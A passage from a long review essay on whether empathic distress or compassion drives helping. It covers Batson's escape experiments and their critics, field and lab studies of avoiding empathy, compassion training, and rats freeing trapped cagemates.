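| Carol | 7 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| All three | 13 of 44 (30%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | 35 of 44 (80%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |

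Combining the results of experiments that differ this much is crude, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the effects. Easy escape reduced helping by 43 percentage points among the less compassionate women. It made almost no difference among the more compassionate women, and with 88 women in that comparison, a reduction of more than about 13 points looks unlikely.

The instructions to Carol's listeners may have done more than arouse compassion. Someone asked to imagine a stranger's feelings may guess that the experimenter hopes she will help, or may come to feel responsible for the stranger. Batson, O'Quin and colleagues (1983) avoided part of this problem by asking people how they felt and comparing those who mainly reported distress with those who mainly reported compassion. According to Batson and Shaw, being able to leave easily reduced helping only among people who mainly reported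 distress. The weakness of this approach is that people who report compassion may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more conscientious.

In one of the 1983 studies, the experimenters made helping more painful by telling participants that the shocks they would receive if they helped would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Now even people who reported a good deal of compassion were, like the distressed, more likely to help when refusing meant they would have to keep watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as compatible with Batson's hypothesis, since fear of pain can outweigh a real wish to help.

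That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why being able to leave mattered. If fear had simply outweighed concern for the victim, people should have helped less whether or not they could leave. The difference between the groups suggests that when helping was going to hurt, the main motive left was the wish to stop watching. If so, compassion may keep people from leaving only when helping is fairly easy, and a distressed carer who is also exhausted may behave much like the women who felt little for Elaine.

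### Whether walking out ends the feeling

In 1991, the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein objected that leaving the room doesn't always end the feeling. If a woman who feels for Elaine expects to think about her all evening, going home won't bring relief. Helping is then her only way to feel better, so she will help for selfish reasons whether or not she can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, noting that hardly anyone believes they could abandon their mother in grave distress and then stop thinking about it.

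Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. In two experiments, compassion went with more helping even among people who expected to stop fairly easily. Batson describes the studies in a later book chapter, *Premature Release of the Prime*, and adds that other research suggested that leaving did stop people in his original experiments from thinking about the victim.

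The answer works well for strangers on a videotape, but it depends on participants believing what an experimenter tells them about their own future thoughts, and some may have doubted it. Few people would believe it about a friend or a parent. In close relationships, it is therefore still hard to separate a wish for the other's good from a wish to be free of worry, because only the other's recovery would satisfy either.

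The objection also does not affect the finding about distress. Most of the less compassionate women who could leave did leave, and presumably expected to feel better.

### Guilt, shame and good excuses

People may also expect to feel guilty or look bad if they refuse to help. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981) argued in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation* that research on compassion and helping should consider what people expect others to think of them. If people expect harsher judgment for ignoring someone they feel for, compassion could make them more likely to help because they fear blame. Approval Reward in Byrnes's theory would have a similar effect.

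Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tried to remove the fear of blame. Their participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from another state, and then had a chance to spend time with her. To make refusal as private as possible for some participants, the experimenters delivered the notes in sealed envelopes for only the participant to read, and promised that Janet would never know anyone had asked. Other participants knew that both Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal. In both conditions, participants asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, so fear of blame cannot explain all of the effect.

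Batson, Dyck and colleagues (1988) reasoned that a good excuse should let people escape their own guilt, just as an exit lets them escape an unpleasant sight. In one study, participants could pledge time to help a young woman in need, on a form that showed how seven earlier students had answered. On some forms five of the seven had agreed to help, and on others only two had, which made refusing seem normal. The excuse reduced helping among people who felt little compassion, but not among people who felt a lot.

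In another study, the excuse for not helping was subtler. Participants could work on a task that earned them tickets in a raffle for $30, a task that spared another student electric shocks, or both. One task used numbers and the other used letters. The experimenters told some participants that most people preferred whichever material the raffle task used. Those participants could then choose the raffle task and tell themselves that they just liked numbers, or letters. Again, compassionate participants did not use the excuse.

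In one of these studies, participants could offer to take another student's shocks, but they had to pass a test first. The experimenters told some of them that most students passed and others that most students failed. Nobody could blame a volunteer for failing a supposedly hard test, so a person who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try. People low in compassion did worse on the supposedly hard test than on the easy one, while people high in compassion did better on the hard one. Effort is harder to fake than a promise, so these test scores are better evidence than pledges to help.

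In these studies, the low-compassion groups helped less when others had refused, and they tried less hard when failure was easy to excuse. An excuse lowers guilt without improving anyone's condition, so it lets people escape without physically leaving the situation.

The studies of guilt cannot rule out every kind of anticipated blame, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sealed envelopes do not hide a decision from God. Many people believe in a God who sees their choices and may punish them. If they also think that God minds more when they ignore someone they feel for, fear of punishment would produce the same results. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with non-believers.

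### Sadness, praise and good news

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, proposed the negative-state relief model, in which compassion makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up, because most adults have learned that helping feels good. Unlike the distress in the aversive-arousal reduction model, this sadness doesn't end when people get away from the unpleasant sight, so they may help even when they could easily leave. Anything else that lifts their mood should work as well as helping.

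In one experiment, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) gave participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants could not expect helping to improve their mood, and Cialdini's group reported that compassion no longer increased their helping. Batson and Shaw reply that the procedure probably distracted people from the person in need, so their compassion may have faded. A group led by David Schroeder did not find support for the model in which people help to feel better.

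Batson and Shaw favour a test in which people expect to have a pleasant, free experience whether or not they help. On Cialdini's model, compassionate people should then help no more than others. Schaller and Cialdini (1988) ran such an experiment and claimed some support, which they admitted was weak. The amount of help offered fitted their model reliably only when the analysis included the time of the semester. Batson and colleagues (1989) ran two similar experiments. In one, participants could take electric shocks for a student of their own sex. In the other, they could help a young woman who was bringing up her brother and sister after their parents' death. In both, compassionate people helped more even when they expected their mood to improve anyway.

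Both sides had a stake in this dispute and used small samples. Batson and Shaw acknowledge that they may be wrong. Negative-state relief is the idea that people help to relieve their own sadness. On balance, the evidence favours Batson, mainly because support for negative-state relief disappeared when the procedure changed, while the link between compassion and helping kept appearing. Sadness may still explain some helping, particularly when the helping is quick and pleasant.

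Helpers might also want credit for helping. Batson, Dyck and colleagues told people that they would have a chance to spare another student electric shocks, then told half of them that, by chance, they would not be doing it. In some cases the threat to the other student also disappeared by chance. Compassionate people's moods improved when the student was safe, whether they had helped her or the threat had disappeared by chance. People who mainly wanted credit should have been disappointed to lose the opportunity to help, so a desire for credit doesn't explain the moods in this study.

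Another possible explanation is that compassionate people help in order to enjoy the other person's relief, which Smith, Keating and Stotland (1989) called empathic joy. They told some potential helpers that they would hear whether their help had worked and told others that they would not. People in the second group could still improve the sufferer's condition, but they would get no good news from doing so. The people the researchers had tried to make more compassionate helped more in both groups, which counts against empathic joy. But a check showed that the attempt to vary compassion had failed. The study is too uncertain to settle the question, because when the researchers sorted people by what they said they felt, compassion no longer went with helping in the group that would hear nothing.

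Batson and his colleagues ran another test in which participants had no way to help. Participants heard an interview with a person in need, then chose between hearing a second interview with her and hearing one with someone else. The experimenters told them she had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better off by then. People who wanted to share her joy should have chosen her more often when good news was likely. Compassionate people chose her more often than others did, and the odds of good news made no consistent difference. Weak evidence suggested that people who felt little compassion preferred to hear from her when she would probably be better off.

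This result is directly relevant to avoidance, because the compassionate people went back even to someone who was probably still miserable. They gave up little by going back, though, and many people who would listen to a sad interview in a laboratory would still put off a visit to a hospital.

### Whether the helper and the sufferer are one

In 1997 Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, proposed an explanation that would undermine all of Batson's comparisons. People who take another's perspective, or who feel close to someone, may come to see part of themselves in the other, a feeling the team called oneness. If so, helping the other is partly helping oneself, and the line between altruism and egoism blurs. They did not mean that people confuse their own bodies with someone else's. They also made an evolutionary argument that kinship, friendship,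 similarity and familiarity are all signs that another person may share one's genes.

In the first of their three studies, 44 men and 46 women at Arizona State each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They then imagined that this person had just been evicted from their apartment, and chose one of seven options for helping, which ranged from doing nothing or providing an apartment guide to offering a place to stay. Participants also rated their sadness, distress and compassion. To measure oneness, they chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and rated how readily they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In all three studies, compassion no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis took oneness into account. The team concluded that compassion is mainly an emotional sign of oneness.

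The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that none of this shows that people take themselves and the other to be the same person. In its example, Sophia saves money at 30 for herself at 70, which is selfish because she will be that older woman. Choosing two overlapping circles does not express the belief that two people are one, and someone who believed he lived in two bodies would be deluded. A person can feel close to his brother and pay his rent while knowing that they are separate people.

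Batson replied with two experiments that avoided what he saw as faults in the earlier method, and he used three measures of merging. Compassion again predicted helping. Oneness and compassion are also hard to separate statistically, because both rise as a relationship becomes closer. When an analysis includes both, the one measured more precisely tends to look like the better predictor of helping. For example, people may rate their closeness to a sister more consistently than the tenderness they feel when they imagine her being evicted.

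The study of the evicted friend also gave participants no way to escape, so it leaves open whether people who feel oneness would stay when they could leave, which is the behaviour that matters for shortcuts. Its findings still matter to AI researchers who train for self-other overlap, because people who felt more overlap were also more willing to help, although a feeling of closeness is not the kind of overlap these researchers train for.

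Cialdini's team made a more damaging criticism of the whole research programme. Batson ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in separate situations, so a different selfish motive could have explained the helping in each. An experiment that ruled out fear of blame, for example, might have left sadness or guilt as a reason to help. A better test would remove several of these motives at once and see whether compassionate people still helped.

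### Small groups of American students

The classic escape experiments had between 11 and 21 women in each group, all students at an American university. According to a note in *Altruism notes Ch12* (Atlantic Books, 2017), from a popular book on altruism, the observers were women because the victim was a woman and men might have felt obliged to be gallant. The note adds that the same experiments with men gave identical results, but it includes no figures for men, and identical results from groups this small would be surprising even if the sexes behaved alike. The 1989 experiment with shocks and Cialdini's studies did include men, so the link between compassion and helping is unlikely to be limited to women.

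Samples this small often give exaggerated results, particularly when journals prefer clear findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites supporting evidence from two larger sources. Eisenberg and Miller (1987) combined many earlier studies and found that people who felt more for others also helped more. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a preregistered online study of 680 people, and the results clearly supported the link between compassion and helping.

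These larger studies confirm that compassion is associated with helping, but they don't confirm Batson's distinctive finding that an easy exit reduces helping among distressed people and not among compassionate people. More than half a dozen experiments support that finding, but most came from one group of researchers, and several used the same videotaped victim. A large replication of the Elaine or Carol experiment, with both sexes and participants from outside universities, would be more useful than another variation.

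### Distress as a motive

The evidence that distress can make people leave is stronger than the evidence that compassion is altruistic. Testing the claim about distress only requires comparing distressed people who can leave with distressed people who cannot. In the three experiments in the table, about 30% of the less compassionate women helped when escape was easy, and 73% helped when it was difficult. Supporters of the egoistic and altruistic explanations both predicted this difference, and no rival theory contradicts it.

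The experiments with similarity and with Carol lowered compassion, and the less compassionate women may have felt little of anything. But an indifferent person would not mind watching eight more trials and would have no reason to trade places. The women who had to stay did mind, whether because the sight upset them or because it would have been embarrassing to refuse and then sit there. The placebo experiment and the 1983 studies separate distress from compassion more directly and support the same conclusion.

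The same results show that distress makes people help when they have no other way out. When escape was difficult, between 64% and 76% of the less compassionate women helped, nearly as many as among the compassionate. This suggests that designers and people who run hospital wards can get a lot of help from people with mixed motives by making escape difficult, as long as no easier way out remains. Researchers can test an AI agent the same way by giving it a way out and seeing whether it keeps helping.

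To show that compassion is purely altruistic, experiments would have to rule out many more motives. Besides fear of divine punishment, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic. Someone may help because a moral principle requires it, because she wants to follow a norm her culture taught her, or out of habit, with no further goal, because helping has worked out well for her before. Batson has said there is no clear evidence on whether upholding a principle can be an ultimate goal. Still, the experiments suggest that the simplest form of egoism, in which people help only to escape an unpleasant sight, is wrong about many compassionate people.

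Much of this dispute makes little difference to the sufferer. Elaine would have been spared her shocks whether the woman who took her place acted from tenderness or from a strict sense of duty. But a woman who only wanted to stop watching would have gone home and left Elaine to take the shocks.

Compassionate people also have ways to escape, which the experiments did not offer. Batson and Shaw note that when helping demands too much, a compassionate person may deny the other person's need, or come to think badly of them and so stop feeling attached to them. Both responses remove the compassion, and with it the reason to help, without doing anything for the sufferer. The women watching Elaine had very little room for either response. They had just seen her flinch and heard her explain why the shocks were so hard for her, and the experimenter was waiting for an answer. They also could not turn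 down the sound, calm Elaine by promising that the next shocks would be milder, or choose beforehand not to watch.

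## Experiments in which people avoid learning of or feeling for others' need

Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid seeing someone suffer. A man who hears that a colleague's husband has died can take the back stairs for a week to avoid what he would feel on meeting her. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of avoidance by giving people a choice before they encounter any sign of distress. In these experiments, people may avoid a person in need, a request, information or the effort of empathizing, and their reasons differ too.

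### Charity tables and a homeless man's appeal

In 1979 Pancer and four colleagues observed how much distance people kept from a charity's appeal in a public place. According to Zaki's review *Empathy* (2014), passers-by avoided the appeal more when a disabled person was staffing it than when a non-disabled person was. They also kept away from information about a charity when it came with a request for money. Zaki's table of studies gives the direction of these effects but not the distances. The finding about the disabled person is hard to interpret because people may have felt awkwardness or prejudice rather than distress.

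Pancer's 1988 follow-up is easier to interpret. He left a charity table unattended in a busy university walkway, with a picture of either a suffering child or a healthy one. People kept farther away from the table when the picture showed the suffering child. In both cases there was a request for money and nobody at the table, so the cost of giving and the embarrassment of refusing someone do not explain the difference. The passers-by may have been avoiding the distress that the picture would cause, or the guilt of walking past without giving.

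In *Empathy Avoidance*, Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994) tested whether people also avoid compassion because they know it will lead them to help. Participants chose which of two versions of a homeless man's appeal for help to hear, one much more moving than the other. Some did not know that they would later have a chance to help him. Others knew and expected helping to require little of them. A third group knew and expected it to require a lot, and they chose the moving version less often than the other two groups.

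The man's story was equally sad for everyone, so a simple dislike of sad stories would have affected all the groups alike. People in the high-cost group seem to have expected that feeling for the man would lead them to help him, and they may have been protecting themselves from their own wish to help. Another possible explanation is that they expected to feel guiltier if they refused him after hearing his most moving plea.

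### "Please give today"

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, measured avoidance among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Over four weekdays in December 2009, they stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of the two main doors of a supermarket near Boston. In some periods the bell ringers rang without speaking or looking at anyone. In others they tried to meet each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today." Assistants in parked cars counted about 17,600 entries and exits.

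The silent bell ringer had little effect on which door people used. With a bell ringer at one door, the spoken request cut traffic through that door by about a third, from 2,563 passings to 1,728. With bell ringers at both doors, it cut traffic through the same door by about a quarter. Traffic through the other main door stayed roughly the same, so the total for the two doors fell by about 800 passings in each of the spoken conditions. The missing shoppers had apparently gone round the corner to a third door marked "recycling", which the researchers had not realised led into the store.

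The researchers returned in 2013 and counted people at all three doors on days with no bell ringers. Each of the four conditions had its own set of time slots in 2009. Total traffic through the two main doors in 2013 was almost the same for all four sets, so the schedule does not explain the missing shoppers. However, the researchers had no count from the 2009 campaign without bell ringers, so shoppers who used the recycling door to avoid a ringer who didn't speak would not show up as avoiders.

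With one bell ringer, the request raised the number of givers by 55% and the money given by 69%, although a third fewer people passed her. Most of the people who went round the corner would therefore probably have given nothing, and they walked about 70 extra feet to avoid saying no.

Trachtman and others repeated the experiment at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, where men sold one-dollar buttons for a little-known kidney charity. Shoppers avoided the sellers there too, though less often, perhaps because this store had no hidden third door. Avoidance was fairly common when the temperature was just above freezing and disappeared at 0°F (−18°C). This fits the condition derived earlier, *C* < *c* + *wS*. Cold weather raises *c*, the burden of taking the shortcut, and when *c* is high enough the shortcut isn't worth taking.

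Andreoni and colleagues think that shoppers were controlling their own empathy, as someone on a diet stays out of a cake shop. In the car park the shopper is calm, and she knows that a direct appeal may move her to give more than she planned. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) explain similar behaviour by social pressure, the unpleasant feeling of refusing someone to their face. In their experiment, residents could tick a "do not disturb" box on a card left on the door before a charity collector called, and many did.

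Andreoni and colleagues accept that social pressure could also explain their results. The supermarket experiment gives no strong reason to prefer empathy as the explanation, because nobody at the doors was suffering. The bell ringers were healthy women of 22, and everybody who heard the bell already knew what the Salvation Army was for. Laboratory games also support the social pressure explanation. Many people who have money to divide with a stranger will pay part of it to leave the game, although the stranger has no particular need. The shoppers avoided a request, and it is unknown what they would have felt about poor families had they stayed.

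### One child or eight

People often feel no more for many sufferers than for one, and sometimes less. Psychologists call this the collapse of compassion, and researchers have found it in several countries. A common explanation is that emotions respond to individuals, so a crowd never stirs much feeling. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed that people could feel a great deal for a crowd but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money.

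They first checked that people expect helping a group to cost more than helping one person. Sixty-one students read about the war in Darfur and saw a photograph of one named child or photographs of eight. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the cost of helping at 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

In the main experiment, 120 students saw the same material. All expected to rate their feelings, and half also expected to be asked afterward how much they would donate. Students who did not expect the donation question reported more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected it reported slightly less for eight, but a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in four. Expecting the question made little difference to compassion for the single child but lowered it for the eight. The question is therefore better described as removing a rise in compassion than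 as causing a collapse.

These students felt more for the crowd when they did not expect to be asked for help, which is still a problem for the idea that crowds cannot stir much feeling. Cameron and Payne also measured how distant the children seemed, whether students thought that helping was someone else's job, and whether they thought help would do any good. None of these varied with the request or the number of children.

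In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt for one, four or eight children. All expected to be asked about donating. Students who said they were good at managing upsetting emotions were less upset by groups than by a single child, while those who said they were bad at it showed no reliable difference. The two kinds of student differed clearly only after about thirty seconds. The skilled students did not become upset by the group and then calm down, so Cameron and Payne conclude that they stopped the feeling from developing. In a third experiment, they told some people to damp down their emotions and others to let themselves feel them. Only those told to damp down their emotions felt less for groups.

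The slider measured how "upset" people were, and Batson used that word to detect distress, so these two feelings are hard to tell apart here. The groups were also small, with about 20 students for each number of children. But if the result holds, skill at managing one's own emotions, which nurses and aid workers seem to need, can also help a person avoid feeling for the victims of the largest disasters.

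### Two decks of cards

These experiments all involved a sad sight, a possible expense or a person to refuse. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) removed the expense and the refusal to test whether people would still rather not empathise. In their empathy selection task, participants choose between two decks of cards and then see a photograph of a stranger. With the empathy deck, they try to feel what the person feels and write about it. With the other, they write a detached description, such as the person's age and gender. Participants usually made 40 choices. Nobody asked them for help, and a timer set the same minimum time for both decks.

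In 11 studies with 1,204 paid online participants, people chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time, where no preference would give 50%, though individuals varied a good deal. The odds of choosing empathy fell by about 2% with each choice, which more than halves them over 40 choices. In one study, participants were on average indifferent between an empathy trial for $2.00 and a detached trial for $1.61. The money was hypothetical, but people who wanted more of it for empathy trials also chose empathy less often.

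One of the studies asked for three emotion words whichever deck people chose, so the decks differed only in whether people had to share the emotion. Participants chose empathy only 41% of the time, so the greater difficulty of writing about feelings than of writing "girl, about eight" does not fully explain their avoidance. In two other studies, participants judged pictures as pleasant or unpleasant, either for themselves or for another person. They chose to judge the other person's reaction 30% and 34% of the time, so they were not just avoiding emotional subjects.

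Distress doesn't explain this avoidance well either. In three studies using happy, angry or sad faces, people avoided sharing happiness as much as sharing anger or sadness. In another study, 193 participants chose between empathising with a refugee child for 3 seconds and for 10. They chose 10 seconds 38% of the time, and those who became more upset were no more likely to avoid the longer option.

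Cameron and colleagues argue that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort and they feel they are bad at it. To test this, they gave participants false feedback in a practice round. Some heard that they were better than 95% of people at the detached task but only 50% at the empathy task, while others heard the reverse. When the feedback favoured detachment, people chose empathy 22% of the time in one study and 33% in another. When it favoured empathy, they chose it 48% and 51% of the time, and the researchers say that they no longer avoided it.

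But people who were told they were good at empathy were also told they were mediocre at the alternative, and even then they did not prefer empathy. Averaging the two kinds of feedback gives 35% and 42%, which suggests that some reluctance remains when neither task has the advantage. The feedback also changed how tiring and unpleasant people found empathy, so the studies do not isolate feeling incompetent as the cause.

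The task differs from ordinary life, where people may hear a baby cry without having chosen to. Participants were also declining to generate a feeling for a stranger's face, which is different from escaping a feeling they already had. Context may also matter a lot. In a further study by the same team, participants who read short descriptions of good and bad events in someone's life chose empathy more often than detachment. They also thought they were better at it, presumably because a story gives people more information. In the study with refugee children, people who chose empathy more often were also willing to give more to a children's charity, though that donation was hypothetical as well.

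### People avoid compassion too

In all the studies in *Caring is Costly* (Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2021), people given a free choice avoided compassion, although Klimecki and Singer's description of its benefits suggests they would seek it out. Participants rated compassion as more mentally taxing than either detachment or empathy, and those who found it most taxing chose it least.

People were more willing to feel compassion for someone close to them than for someone distant, and they found it less taxing. In the last study, which used more detailed and immersive pleas for help, participants preferred escaping to feeling compassion. But they were just as keen to escape when the alternative was to stay detached, so they may have disliked the plea itself.

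These results count against treating distress simply as the bad response to suffering and compassion as the good one. They do not contradict Batson's escape experiments, in which women who already felt compassion stayed to help when they could have left. Scheffer and colleagues instead asked people whether they wanted to start feeling compassion. Compassion may well keep a person helping once she feels it, but she may still prefer not to start feeling it for a stranger, especially on request. The experiment with the homeless man's appeal supports this, since people who expected compassion to be effective turned the appeal down. Training in compassion might make it less effortful, but the people who most need the training may not choose it.

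### Distress, cost, effort and social pressure

Zaki tries to explain this variety with a single account in which empathy depends on motives. He asks why people often catch others' feelings without meaning to, yet fail to feel anything for a rival or a stranger. He argues that people avoid empathy to escape pain, to save money or time, and to keep it from interfering with competition, as when a boxer would rather not think about his opponent's headache. They seek it because others' happiness is pleasant and because they want to belong and to seem kind.

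Zaki describes three ways people act on these motives. They can choose their situations, as the shoppers did, turn their attention elsewhere, or reinterpret what they see by deciding that the sufferer is exaggerating, is to blame or deserves to suffer. People can do any of these without intending to, and before any feeling arises. Zaki's list, like Byrnes's list of ways to switch off sympathy, leaves out silencing the sufferer.

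Batson found that people help more when they cannot leave, and most of his participants in that position did help. But people who cannot leave may instead come to feel that the victim is not worth helping. In an experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons (1966), people watched someone receive electric shocks, and those who expected to keep watching thought worse of the victim than those who expected the shocks to end.

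An account like Zaki's, with six motives and three methods, can explain almost any result after the fact. For example, Zaki lists the Darfur experiments under both avoiding pain and avoiding cost. The account is more useful for sorting experiments by the motive each one isolates. Mental effort, which Zaki did not list among the main reasons for avoidance, now needs to be added to those motives.

| Experiment | What people avoided | Best-supported reason | Main rival |
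|---|---|---|---|
| Pancer's unattended table (1988) | A picture of a suffering child | Distress | Expected guilt |
| Shaw and colleagues | The more moving version of an appeal | Cost of helping | Expected guilt |
| Andreoni and colleagues | A spoken request | Social pressure | Fear of being moved to give |
| Cameron and Payne | Feeling for eight children | Cost of helping | Distress |
| Cameron and colleagues | Trying to share a stranger's feelings | Mental effort | Dislike of a vague task |
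| Scheffer and colleagues | Trying to feel compassion | Mental effort | Dislike of sad material |

The remedy depends on why people avoid others' need. A charity can ask for less if its supporters fear the expense, or let them opt out beforehand if they dread refusing a collector. Neither change would help people who find it hard to imagine a stranger's life, but a detailed story might.

Distress has the least experimental support here as a reason for avoidance, partly because few of these experiments isolated it. The most direct evidence comes from a study of volunteering by Davis and colleagues (1999), which found that people prone to empathic distress were less willing to take on work with disfigured patients or victims of sexual assault. This held for students imagining what they would do and for members of the public who actually volunteered. Such people may still do a great deal of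 good in a charity's office or shop, but the patients then depend on volunteers who are less easily distressed.

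## Experiments that change how much distress the helper feels

Volunteers who are prone to distress may differ from others in many ways, so something other than distress could explain their reluctance to work with disfigured patients. A stronger test is to raise or lower someone's distress and see what else changes. Psychologists have done this in people, mainly through mental training, and neuroscientists have done it in rats with a drug.

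### Training people to share pain and then to feel warmth

In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2013) compared 28 women who learned loving-kindness meditation with 30 who learned a technique for memorising lists. Both groups trained for one six-hour day, went to evening classes and practised at home. The meditators pictured someone they loved, such as a child, and tried to extend the same warmth to themselves and eventually to strangers.

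Before and after the training, the women lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 short silent clips from news and documentaries. Half showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed ordinary life. After each clip they rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10.

Compassion training increased positive feelings about both kinds of clip. The researchers had expected it to reduce negative feelings too, but those did not change. Before the training, women who reported more empathy also tended to report more negative feelings (a correlation of 0.69). Afterwards the correlation was 0.15, while in the memory group it stayed high. This might mean that the women had learned to share feelings while suffering less. But their empathy for people in the everyday clips had also risen, and the researchers think this may explain the weaker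 correlation.

In the follow-up study, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and Singer first tried to make 25 women feel worse. For about a week, the women practised feeling other people's suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". They then spent about a week on compassion training. Another 28 women had memory training both times.

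According to Klimecki and Singer, the empathy training increased negative feelings, even about the clips of ordinary life. After the compassion training, negative feelings returned to their original level and positive feelings rose. However, all the women in the first group took the two courses in the same order and none stopped after the empathy week, so their negative feelings might have faded anyway once they were no longer spending their evenings trying to feel other people's pain. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* classifies the study as non-randomised and reports that women who practised more did not show larger effects.

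Relying on self-reports is another weakness. In the 2013 study, the researchers encouraged the women to use their new skill while watching the second set of clips. After a day of learning to feel warmth, and knowing that their teachers hoped it had worked, the women may have overrated their positive feelings. The unchanged negative feelings are more convincing, because the researchers had predicted a change.

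Researchers have also lowered distress without any training. In *Hedione Reduces Subjective Vicarious Stress*, people exposed to an odorant called Hedione reported much less distress at watching someone else under stress than a comparison group did, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Their compassion was also lower, by 0.35 standard deviations, but with only 37 people a gap of that size could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that distress can fall a good deal without compassion falling as far, though it is too small to rule out a moderate loss of compassion.

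### Whether trained people help more

Women in the 2013 study also played the Zurich Prosocial Game, a computer treasure hunt for real money in which gates block the players' paths. Each gate needs a key of the right colour, keys are scarce, and a player can use one to free somebody else. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) found that compassion training increased helping but memory training did not. When the other player could not return the favour, the women who had practised most helped most often.

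In a study by Weng and colleagues (2013), two weeks of compassion training made people spend more of their own money to correct unfairness between two other players. Condon and colleagues (2013) used a less artificial test, whether participants would give up their seat to a person on crutches. People who had taken a meditation course did so more often than people on a waiting list, but a course in mindfulness, which trains attention, worked as well as one in compassion. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023) reports small gains in compassion for others, of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, both from mindfulness and from emotional exercises in pairs.

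People who sign up to become more compassionate may help more because they expect to, or because they think the researchers expect it. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) tried to control for this by randomly assigning 57 adults to three four-week programmes. One group practised compassion meditation for about 20 minutes a day. Another used a saltwater nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, a hormone the researchers described as increasing compassion. All three groups listened to a short true story of someone's suffering each day, and the third group did nothing else.

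Before and after the programme, participants heard 24 such stories and could give part of their earnings to a charity helping the person in each one. The change in the meditators' giving was $8.17 per story higher than in the group that only heard stories (95% confidence interval $2.22 to $14.11). It was $5.95 higher than in the placebo spray group, but the interval ran from −$2.33 to $14.23, so meditation may have had no advantage over the placebo.

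The meditators' giving hardly rose. The gap between the groups appeared mostly because people who only heard stories gave less and felt less compassion after four weeks. Hearing about suffering every day, with nothing to do about it, seems to have dulled their response, and meditation prevented this. But the meditators also spent about ten times as long on their daily task as the others, and all the participants had said in advance that they were willing to give. So there is fairly good evidence that short training courses increase helping soon afterwards, but weak evidence that compassion is the ingredient that matters.

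### What a brain scan can reveal about motives

Brain scans provide evidence that does not depend on self-reports. In the 2014 study, empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and anterior middle cingulate cortex, which also respond to a person's own pain. Compassion training increased activity in other regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum, which earlier studies had linked to reward, love and affiliation.

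Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Empathic care and distress*, developed two markers based on patterns of activity across the whole brain, one for a warm, tender response to suffering and one for an upset response. In the 2021 trial, the markers for both care and distress rose somewhat in the meditators compared with the other groups, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

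The separate patterns of brain activity for compassion and distress are good evidence that compassion is more than a mild form of distress. They are less useful for telling whether a person wants the other to be better off or only wants to feel better, because regions linked to reward would probably become active in either case. If someone had scanned Hobbes as he gave the beggar sixpence, activity in those regions could have meant that he was pleased the old man would eat, or that he was glad to be out of pain himself. Most brain regions also take part in many activities. Ashar and colleagues list several possible interpretations of the increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, including greater concern for others' welfare and a greater feeling of closeness.

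The division between the two networks is also less clear than the training studies suggest. According to *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering*, a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies of compassion found consistent activity in the anterior insula, which the empathy training had affected, but not in the orbitofrontal cortex. One possible reason is that few of the 16 studies used loving-kindness meditation.

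Brain activity also has to predict what people do. In the 2021 trial, meditators whose medial orbitofrontal response increased more tended to report larger gains in compassion (correlation 0.50), but the correlation with their donations was weaker (0.28) and could be due to chance. Repeating Batson's procedure in a scanner would be more informative, because it could test whether the distress marker predicts who leaves when leaving is easy.

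### Rats that free a trapped cagemate

Experiments on rats can change distress more directly. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported putting a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a plastic tube. Only a rat outside the tube could easily open the door. The free rats got no reward, but many learned to open the door over several days. They did not open tubes that were empty or held an object.

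Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, tested whether a free rat has to be upset to help a trapped one. Before each of 12 daily sessions, they injected 16 free rats with midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug. Three other groups of 16 received salt water, no injection, or nadolol, which blocks physical signs of arousal but does not enter the brain. In a separate test, with 8 rats in each group, the tube contained chocolate chips instead of a trapped rat.

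| Treatment of the free rat | Average openings in 12 days, trapped cagemate | Average openings in 12 days, chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
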